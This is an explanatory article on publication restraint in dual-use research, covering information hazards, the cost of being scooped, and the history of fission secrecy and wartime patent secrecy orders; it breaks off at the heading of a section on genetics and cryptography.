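# Publication restraint in dual-use research and who bears its cost

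## What publication restraint is and what it costs

Publication restraint is any decision to delay, cut, limit or withhold research results because someone might misuse them. Scientists, journals, employers, funders or governments may make the decision. Physicists tried it with nuclear fission in 1939, and AI companies practise it with some of their models and findings in 2026. Between those dates, biologists, cryptographers and computer security researchers each developed their own versions.

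The benefit of restraint and its cost tend to fall on different people. If a lab keeps a dangerous method out of print, everyone is slightly safer, but the lab may lose time, money and credit for its discovery. The size of that loss, and whether anybody shares it, affects how many people will continue to exercise restraint.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), US security policy traditionally used the phrase only for work with both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics the classic case. The label could even be a compliment, since military research sometimes led to useful civilian products. During the Cold War, the United States and its NATO allies built export controls to keep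 dual-use technology from the Soviet Union. Biology became the main concern later, when the terrorist attacks of the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001 made officials worry about small groups as well as states.

Taken literally, "dual-use research" covers almost all of biology. A study of how a virus enters a cell helps people who design vaccines and might help someone who wants a weapon. US policy therefore defined a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. The 2012 definition, given in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, covers life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could apply directly to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The 2024 version, as given in Texas Tech University's *Research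 Subject to Category 1 Oversight*, refers to misuse "with no, or only minor, modification". ASPR announced that the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026, so "dual-use research of concern" is now a term from an earlier set of federal rules.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined a broader philosophical concept, the information hazard, as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguished a data hazard, where the danger lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough for a capable reader to fill in the rest. Sometimes the valuable information is simply that something can be done. Bostrom also described an attention hazard,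 where drawing attention to one especially potent possibility among thousands can help an adversary, even if all the facts are already public.

Cutting the specifics from a paper somewhat reduces a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard. Visible restraint can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the government tried to ban it.

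### Forms of restraint

The mildest form of restraint is delay. In 2005 a US health official wrote to a journal about a paper that modelled a botulinum attack on the milk supply, and the journal held the paper back while its representatives met government officials. Redaction goes further, since the paper is published without the hazardous details. Under managed access, the authors or a custodian share those details, the data or the model only with approved people and under certain conditions. A vaccine group might receive the full methods while the journal's other readers get a summary.

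The next form of restraint is non-publication, which means withholding the result entirely. The authors or an editor usually make this decision, which, unlike classification, has no legal force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for the US Congress, the federal government bars the publication of fundamental research only when the security concern is serious enough to classify it.

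The strictest form of restraint is not doing the work at all. The US Government took this approach in July 2026, when it barred federal agencies from funding what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The term roughly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and that could have serious consequences for society.

Real cases often fall between these forms. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) set out a scale of disclosure for software that runs from the idea alone through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and trained models to source code and a ready-made product. The less researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the result. Science rewards researchers with reputation for publishing, and Hagendorff asked whether the reputation gained from an intriguing publication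 is worth the risk that others turn it into a weapon.

### Priority, the wage of science

A scientist who discovers something basic usually cannot sell it. Nobody can patent the shape of a natural protein in the United States, and once the shape is public anyone can use it. The reward is priority, the credit that science gives to whoever publishes a result first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that this recognition is the only property right a scientist has in a discovery. Priority brings citations, jobs and grants. The system also benefits the public, because scientists have to disclose a result to claim priority and so have a reason to publish quickly.

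Rewarding whoever publishes first penalises anyone who waits. A team that is scooped, meaning that someone else publishes the same result first, has trouble proving that it would have got there alone. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David suggested in 1994 that this problem of proof may be one reason science gives the runner-up so little. A lab that withholds a finished result out of caution faces the same problem, because outsiders can't easily tell it from a lab that never had the result.

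Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested economists' long-held assumption that the winner of a scientific race takes everything. They studied structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Nearly all journals in the field require authors to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive keeps each deposit hidden until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two or more teams had deposited structures of the same or a closely similar protein before any of them could have seen another's entry. They counted the team whose structure was released first as the winner. The losing team had already finished its work, so it would probably have been first if the rival had not existed.

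They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the sample. In one of them, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, solved the structure of the same enzyme complex. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine but deposited its structure one week later, and the structure came out two months after Irvine's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and drew 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and drew 39.

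Across all the races the penalty was real but a good deal milder than winner-take-all.

| Outcome | Effect of losing the race |
|---|---|
| Publication at all | 2.6 percentage points less likely (winners: 88%) |
| Paper in a top-10 journal | about 20% less likely (winners: 32%) |
| Citations in five years | 21% fewer (winners: 29 on average) |
| Share of the pair's citations | 44%, against 56% for the winner |

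Losing papers get fewer citations mostly because they appear in lower-ranked journals. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the losing paper had 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Editors at the top journals seem to want novelty. Of the losing papers that did get into journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival's structure came out. A manuscript held back for a safety check before submission would lack that advantage if a rival published first. Some journals are more open to losing papers, and *PLoS Biology* has a formal policy of considering them.

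The effect on citations also depends on the length of the gap. When the two structures came out within a month of each other, Hill and Stein found no difference in citations. When the gap was about eight months, the second paper had roughly half as many as the first. They interpret this pattern cautiously because scooped authors partly choose how long to take to publish, but it suggests that a short hold on a paper may lose it few citations and a long hold many.

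A lab's reputation also affects how the citations are split. When a well-known lab beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the pair's citations. When the obscure lab won, it received 46%. Waiting is therefore easier for a well-known lab than for an obscure one.

These figures may apply only partly to restraint. Like a lab whose paper is in pre-publication review, the losing teams had complete results and could do little except wait, but none of them had chosen to wait for safety reasons. Winning was also not quite random, since teams from top universities won slightly more often, though adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimates. A protein has one correct structure, so two papers on it are close substitutes. A second paper might keep more of its value in a field with more open-ended questions, and less in pure mathematics, where replication adds little. Proof of independent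 work seems unlikely to fully protect the credit of a lab that delays publication, since every losing team had a dated deposit showing that it had finished independently and still lost credit.

Scientists believe the risk of being scooped is much greater than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. The rate in the archive is about 3%, or 8% among projects more like the one in the survey question. The biologists also expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped, but the measured loss was 21%. Because people act on the risk they perceive, this fear may discourage restraint more than the actual penalty justifies.

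### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. A lab has a finished result that includes a hazardous step. If it publishes at once, it pays nothing and keeps the credit. If it waits for a review, it spends 5 units on the review and runs a 30% chance that a rival publishes first, which would cost it 40 units. The expected cost of waiting is

0.30 × 40 + 5 = 17 units.

Suppose also that the review would spare the public 200 units of harm by catching the hazardous step, provided that no rival publishes the same step in the meantime. There is a 70% chance that no rival does, so the expected benefit is 140 units. If that benefit is spread evenly over eight billion people, the lab's ten members together receive less than a millionth of a unit, while they lose 17 units because of the review. Economists call the benefit to everyone else an externality, which is a harm or benefit that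 an action brings to people who had no part in it.

Society loses less from a review than the lab does. When the rival publishes first, it gains much of the credit that the lab loses, so a large part of the 12 units of expected scooping loss is not a loss to society. Society's loss is closer to the 5 units for the review, plus whatever people who needed the result lose from the delay. A review can therefore be well worth having even if no lab would choose it for itself.

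The private cost of waiting is sensitive to the risk of losing the race. If the risk is 3%, as in the protein archive, instead of the invented 30%, the cost is 6.2 units. At the 27% that the biologists expected, it is 15.8. Neither percentage measures the risk during a real safety review, and a long hold would presumably carry more risk than the ordinary wait for a journal.

Sums like these leave out the freedom of scientists to communicate. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) count that freedom as a value in its own right. They accept that censorship seems justifiable in some cases, given how catastrophic some applications could be, but they warn that regulators may use simple cost-benefit reasoning to excuse too much control. The 140 units in the example depend entirely on someone's guess about harm, so a regulator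 who wanted to stop a paper could always guess higher.

A second lab doing the same work without review avoids that burden, and it sometimes gets the credit that the first lab has put at risk. The more careful lab may respond by leaving the field, keeping the project quiet, or describing it in terms that do not trigger a review. Otherwise, it continues at a disadvantage and is sometimes beaten to results. Each of these outcomes leaves more of the work, or more of the influence over it, with people who worry less about the risks. Because any single lab can publish alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for all the others, a pattern that theorists call the unilateralist's curse.

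This is a particular problem when the research itself would make the world safer. For example, a group might look for the mutations that would let an animal virus spread between people, so that health officials can watch for them. This was one of the arguments for the disputed bird flu experiments of 2011. If careful virologists give up such projects, health officials may never get the warning, or may get it from a less careful lab. The Congressional Research Service also cautioned legislators that federal pre-publication review, licences for researchers and limits on which laboratories may do the work might all reduce the number and quality of studies, but it did not measure the effect.

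Some evidence suggests that competition makes scientists less careful about the quality of their data. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that Hill and Stein also found that scientists in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that their work was of significantly lower quality. The same pressure could plausibly shorten safety checks, but Hill and Stein did not test this.

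### Safeguards, silence and the possible payers

The 17 units in the example combine two costs. Five pay for a safeguard, and the other twelve are the expected price of silence.

Safeguards include secure laboratories, staff training, protected computers and risk assessments, all of which take staff time. Under the US Government's July 2026 policy, an investigator who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project could amount to dangerous gain-of-function research. If it could, the investigator and an institutional committee of at least five people assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. An independent body then reviews the proposal, with a target of 90 days. If the project goes ahead, the committee checks the plan at least once a year. These requirements apply even if the lab later publishes its work in full.

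A lab that withholds a result forgoes the credit, citations and follow-on work that publication would bring, and loses the readers who would have found its mistakes. A theorist who withholds a one-page idea spends nothing on safeguards but may give up all the credit, while a high-containment laboratory that publishes in full pays for safeguards but keeps the credit. A funder can include safeguards in a grant's budget, and some theorists have proposed that labs insure against the risks of their research. It is harder to compensate researchers for losing credit for being first, because that credit consists of other people's recognition.

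Junior researchers may be among those harmed by restraint. Hill and Stein found that novices, those with seven years or less since their first publication, who lost a race to publish received 34% fewer citations to their later work over the next five years than novices who won. They were also 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences and medicine. Veterans who lost received 16% fewer citations, and almost all of them kept publishing. In absolute numbers, though, veterans lost more highly cited papers, since they had more to lose. The estimates become smaller and less certain over ten years.

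Institutions and funders may also bear some of the cost. They staff the committees and equip the laboratories, and when a result is withheld, they have paid for knowledge that hardly anyone can use.

Other scientists, vaccine developers, health officials and, eventually, patients also lose research they would have used. After the July 2026 policy, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would hamper the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM represents people whose grants are at stake, and the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Still, this loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have been helped by an experiment that never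 took place.

Restraint can fail if a rival publishes the method, an insider leaks it, or a skilled reader works out what a redacted paper left out. Any resulting harm falls on members of the public who had no say in the research, and the lab that waited does not get its 17 units back.

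## Fission papers and secret patents, 1935–1954

Leo Szilard was arguing for publication restraint in nuclear physics before anyone had discovered fission. A Hungarian physicist, he had come to England in 1933 to escape the Nazi persecution of Jews. There he realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more, those could strike other atoms and set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart (1976) reconstructed this history from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*. He explains that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict how others used his work.

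In 1935 Szilard also proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think action premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists had little enthusiasm for his plans. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted patents for the money. They also considered secrecy alien to science, which depends on open criticism.

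In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He sent the letter in December 1938 and cancelled it five weeks later, after hearing about fission.

### The attempt of 1939

Scientists in Europe had found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two. A chain reaction would require each split nucleus to release enough new neutrons to replace those that were lost, and nobody had yet measured whether it did. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep the answer secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. By Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not a remote possibility "if it means that we may die of it".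 Szilard thought both he and Fermi were trying to be conservative, Fermi by playing down the possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was likely to try the same experiment. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject. He would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy, so the French now knew that they had a competitor and had good reason to expect him to publish. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of halting publication. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases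 neutrons.

Szilard had meanwhile made the same discovery. He had no job, only permission to work at Columbia for three months, and he had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent the radium for the experiment. He and Fermi, each with a co-worker or two, sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi about whether to publish. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and had the journal hold the papers.

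When they learned of the French paper, Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had not published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that Joliot would have to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their results, because otherwise they would see his work without sharing theirs. This assumed that Joliot needed American data more than he needed to publish first.

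On 31 March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf sent the French a definite plan. Physicists would submit their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Authors would meanwhile send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Weart explains that submission would certify who had made a discovery first, so the plan tried to protect priority while keeping the result from Germany.

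The plan quickly won the support of the British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's journal to cooperate. The editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers, joined as well. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide such results from military experts but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Eugene Wigner, who was helping to recruit the British, warned that American scientists might lose out if they delayed publication and scientists in other countries did not. The main thing the plan still lacked was the agreement of the French.

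Joliot's team answered around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard replied that this work concerned a few neutrons that appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction, and that the Carnegie group had agreed to cooperate. The French cabled back that Joliot thought they should publish now.

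The French physicists later recalled several reasons:

- Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.
- If others broke the pact, those others would eclipse them, and without the credit for being first they might struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power.
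- They did not believe that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany and the Soviet Union.

They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. This was correct for the bomb physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.

Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that his only reasons were that others were working on the problem and that journals and newspapers had already described its consequences for energy. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. The worries about credit and money come from later recollections, including Kowarski's 1967 testimony to a US board that dealt with patent compensation, so it is hard to know how much they mattered in April 1939. They are plausible, though, because in March the same American news service had wrongly described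 the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie group's work, and the French had probably seen the report.

Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gave another explanation, that Joliot apparently refused because one American letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In each version, Joliot had little trust in the pact because somebody else seemed to have published already.

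According to *Nuclear Fission*, a history of the reaction to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb of terrible power had come closer, but few physicists examined the prospect carefully because they expected it to concern the next generation. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard had already spread, but the number of neutrons per fission, a data hazard, was still unpublished.

A similar mistake helped end the restraint in New York. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, had to decide whether to release the held papers. Rabi told him that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results, and concluded that they had spread too far to keep secret. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet. Rabi also warned Szilard that he was the only one in the Columbia group who wanted secrecy, and that this would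 make his position there difficult and eventually impossible. Pegram decided to publish the papers.

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences. Weart concludes that it led to officially supported research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union, and calls the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous. Several teams were close to the same measurement,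 so secrecy might have delayed others by months rather than years, but these were the last months before the war.

### Compensation and censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued almost as before. Szilard could now approach a government body, a small committee under Lyman Briggs that President Roosevelt had set up after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein.

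When Szilard raised secrecy with Briggs, he added compensation to his scheme, probably because younger physicists at Columbia had objected to the earlier version. He wrote that a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself" makes a sacrifice by not publishing, and that nobody should ask for it without offering something in return. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Hill and Stein's later figures on novices who lost a race to publish suggest that Szilard was right to worry most about the young.

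In late May 1940, Leo Szilard sought $15,000 to prepare a large experiment with uranium and graphite, including about $12,000 for a year's salaries. He proposed to make the salaries somewhat higher than usual because a ban on publishing would damage his collaborators' careers. Higher pay could keep a young physicist in the field, but future employers still wouldn't know what the physicist had discovered.

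The Briggs committee remained almost inactive. At a meeting in April 1940, the only answer Szilard got on secrecy was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists organise their own censorship. Szilard joined Columbia's payroll in November at a low salary of $4,000 a year. A larger one might have looked bad, because he had pressed the government to fund a project that might still come to nothing.

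Szilard had already begun to withhold work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper calculating how a uranium-graphite reactor could work, and he asked the editor to delay printing it. Weart presents this as the one step entirely within Szilard's power. In his reminiscences Szilard also described it as a way to put pressure on the government: he would publish unless officials asked him not to and were willing to act on the matter. Einstein drew attention to the paper in a letter, which Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, passed on, and the committee met again. The unpublished result thus gave Szilard some influence, but only because he had such an intermediary. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, had less to bargain with. In late April Szilard persuaded him to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

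The most consequential secret of that spring was how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor of the kind Szilard had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. Carbon, in the form of graphite, was the only practical candidate, and it would work only if it absorbed hardly any neutrons. Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum for Briggs, explained how the decision to go ahead with a large experiment depended on this measurement. If carbon absorbed many neutrons, the experiment would fail and there would be no reason to start it. If it absorbed extremely few, everyone would favour going ahead at once. If the value was in between, physicists would have to run the experiment to find out whether it worked. The experiment called for about 100 tons of graphite, at a cost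 of $33,000 to $53,000, and perhaps 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, which cost about $100,000 for 20 tons.

Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard suggested that they keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

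Weart writes only that publication might "conceivably" have altered the course of the war. The American value could have led the Germans to check their own, but they would still have needed the graphite, the uranium and the will to pay for a large project. The secrecy also worked partly by luck, because it left uncorrected a German error that nobody in New York could have foreseen. It hurt allies as well, since the French physicists who escaped to England had also committed to deuterium, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

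In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting that they had observed the first and most essential step of the process Turner had predicted. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Szilard's method depended on physicists or their friends recognising the danger in the physicists' work, and neither McMillan and Abelson nor their friends had done so.

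Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had been organizing a more systematic check on publication. In the spring of 1940 he proposed censorship to a division of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set up a committee for all fields of possible military interest and put Breit in charge of its uranium subcommittee. He began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, editors sent him doubtful papers, and he circulated them among the subcommittee and told the editors whether to publish. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

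Within a few weeks Breit's subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission, without any law or government participation. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects on a war footing. Weart likewise attributes the success to the extraordinary coincidence that the most dangerous scientific secret in history appeared just as the greatest war began. Breit's design probably also helped, because it required only the editors' cooperation, whereas Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory. Fear of foreign competitors had also faded, because French, British and German physicists had already stopped publishing.

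Smyth called the arrangement very successful but added that most physicists soon joined war work, which reduced the flow of papers almost to nothing. The committee therefore never had to restrain years of publication in a large peacetime field. Breit had promised credit, but in 1945 Smyth could only hope that the papers would appear after the war, at least in part, so that the authors would get proper recognition.

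### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

The physicists held back by agreement, but inventors who applied for US patents could be ordered to keep their work secret. On 1 July 1940 Congress revived a First World War programme that let the Patent Office issue secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to disclose an invention and suspend the patent application. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to the firms that received them. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, about one for every 25 applications. They covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other things. At the peak, they applied to roughly one in every three or four patents in the field that included radar.

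Patent examiners forwarded any application that seemed to bear on national defence to technical staff from four war agencies for review. The patent office issued a secrecy order if any one agency recommended it, but lifted an order only if all four agreed. The most cautious agency therefore decided the outcome, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. An official at the time noted a natural tendency to play it safe and leave orders in place.

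The inventor received a standard letter that threatened a fine, prison and the loss of the patent for any disclosure. From 1941 the maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The letter suggested offering the invention to the government, and an inventor who did so could seek payment for its use if the patent was eventually granted. Inventors could not appeal the secrecy order. The Patent Office still considered secret applications when deciding which of two inventors came first, so inventors seem to have kept their claim to priority. They lost the exclusive right to the invention, and usually the chance to sell it, for as long as the order lasted. They could also lose rights abroad. National Cash Register, for example, faced the loss of patent rights in Britain because a US order prevented it from pursuing its application there.

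A general order lifted most of the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945. Officials had lifted others earlier, mostly in the same year, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of 1945, chiefly on nuclear energy. Because so many orders ended at about the same time, early applications usually stayed secret much longer than late ones. Secret applications from 1940 took about 2.5 years longer to become patents than others of the same year and type, roughly double the usual wait. The extra delay was about ten months for applications from 1943, and Gross found no clear difference for those from 1945.

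Gross studied firms and other patent owners that had patents before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. He tested whether those with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy were less likely to file in the same technology area afterwards. Before the war, owners with larger and smaller shares had shown no clear difference in trend. He could not simply compare firms before and after their first order, because only a firm that is actively filing patents can receive one, and such firms tend to keep filing.

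The table gives the estimated drop, in percentage points, in an owner's chance of filing any patent in an area if all, rather than almost none, of its wartime applications there became secret.

| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 30 | 25 |
| Small (fewer than 20 pre-war patents) | 67 | 65 | 40 |
| Large | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
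| Without a government research contract | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| With a government research contract | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The contracts in the table were with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the wartime research effort. A contractor had a government customer for its invention and could ask permission to show it to military suppliers, while a small firm without a contract could neither sell its invention nor discuss it. Gross measured the effects of size and contracts separately, so the table has no figure for small firms without contracts. But these firms had both characteristics associated with heavy losses. Firms whose pre-war patents were all in one technology area also suffered badly, and many stopped patenting altogether, presumably because they had no other area to turn to.

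The orders also affected people who never received one. Gross used later patents that cited an invention as a sign that others had built on it. Because secret inventions were more important than average and so not directly comparable with ordinary patents, he compared those kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly, measuring each against other patents of the same year and type. Among firms without a research contract, secret patents from 1945, which were secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern. The gap came mainly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross infers that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, while the original ideas survived.

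Gross found signs of lost sales in the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest US chemical manufacturer and the recipient of the most secrecy orders. He searched five editions from 1938 to 1956 for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Other firms may have sold products that did the same job, so customers may have lost less than Du Pont did.

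The secrecy seems to have worked. Gross traced more than 1,000 new technical terms from the titles of wartime patents through the text of other patents and the millions of books Google has scanned. Until 1945, writers used the terms from secret patents no more often than the other terms. When the orders ended, use of the terms from secret patents jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but it can't show whether spies obtained them or engineers discussed them in private.

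Patent records have other limits. A firm that stops filing patents may have stopped inventing, or it may be keeping its inventions as trade secrets. Gross leans towards the first explanation for small firms, because large firms would be more likely to switch to trade secrets, yet their patenting changed less. Patents did not list citations to earlier work until 1947, so the study misses some of the first follow-on inventions. The archives identify only about three-quarters of the secrecy orders. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross could not estimate how much invention the country lost overall.

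Breit's promise had dealt with scientific credit, which mattered most to academic physicists. The right to sell was worth much more to a small manufacturer than a dated record of who came first. Payment for government use did little for a firm whose invention the government did not want.

### Permanent powers

After the war Congress turned these emergency measures into permanent law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category, restricted data, that covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Commentators later called such information "born secret", because it was secret without any official decision and stayed secret unless the government declassified it. Penalties for mishandling it included death. The law left unclear whether it applied to people who had never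 worked for the government and had worked out such information on their own.

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the first people to run into this problem, nine young physicists and other scientists at the University of Pennsylvania. They had worked on radar during the war and had no secrecy obligations to the bomb project. In the autumn of 1945 they held seminars on how the bomb worked, using pre-war papers and Smyth's official account, and turned their notes into a book. They wanted to show that secrecy was futile because any competent physicist could do the same.

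One chapter described how to compress a uranium core by imploding it evenly from all sides. Without knowing it, the authors had described a simplified version of the Nagasaki bomb's design. Even the word "implosion" was taboo among officials. Their publisher's reviewers were worried, so the authors voluntarily sent the manuscript to the War Department and asked it to confirm that summaries of public information were unrestricted.

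The government's reviewers could not point to the dangerous passage without confirming that it was correct. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, urged the department to say that the book did not involve the project's work and make no further comment. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, insisted on cutting the section on bomb design. An official accused the group that wrote the book of having seen secret reports. William Stephens, who led the group, replied that one suspicious figure came from a remark by Bohr in the *New York Times* and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. The group agreed to the cut but asked Groves for a letter clearing them of suspicion, which he declined to write.

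Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947, did not know about the cut and feared that they might be liable under the new law if the chapter appeared. They also wanted to recover the 30 or 40 copies already in circulation, and an FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory everyone who had one. In February 1948 the commission refused to approve the book in its existing form. The book came out late that year without the section on bomb design, and attracted almost no notice because its contents were stale. Around the same time Robert Vought, who had worked on it as a graduate student, had to defend his part in the book at a security clearance hearing.

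Stephens realised that the group could have avoided the trouble by not consulting the government. Wellerstein notes that this implies the government would not have acted if they had simply published. They had offered to let the government check their work, and as a result they lost two years, their original publisher and most of their readers. Any scientist who watched the affair had a reason not to consult the government next time. The ban on discussing implosion may have delayed another country slightly, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb before the United States declassified the idea in 1951.

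The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened civilian nuclear power to private companies and kept the category of restricted data, but how far that category applied to private work remained uncertain. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works that an activist had compiled from public sources. Appeal judges doubted that such an account could be a secret, and the government dropped the case before they ruled.

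For other inventions, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 kept the wartime restrictions and penalties but corrected two of the programme's harshest features. An order now lasts one year unless the agency that requested it asks for a renewal, and the inventor can appeal. Inventors can also claim compensation for damage caused by an order, as well as for government use of the invention. The Patent Office's secrecy orders on cryptography caused a dispute in the 1970s, but it has used the power sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015, it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

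## Voluntary limits in genetics and cryptography, 1974–1985

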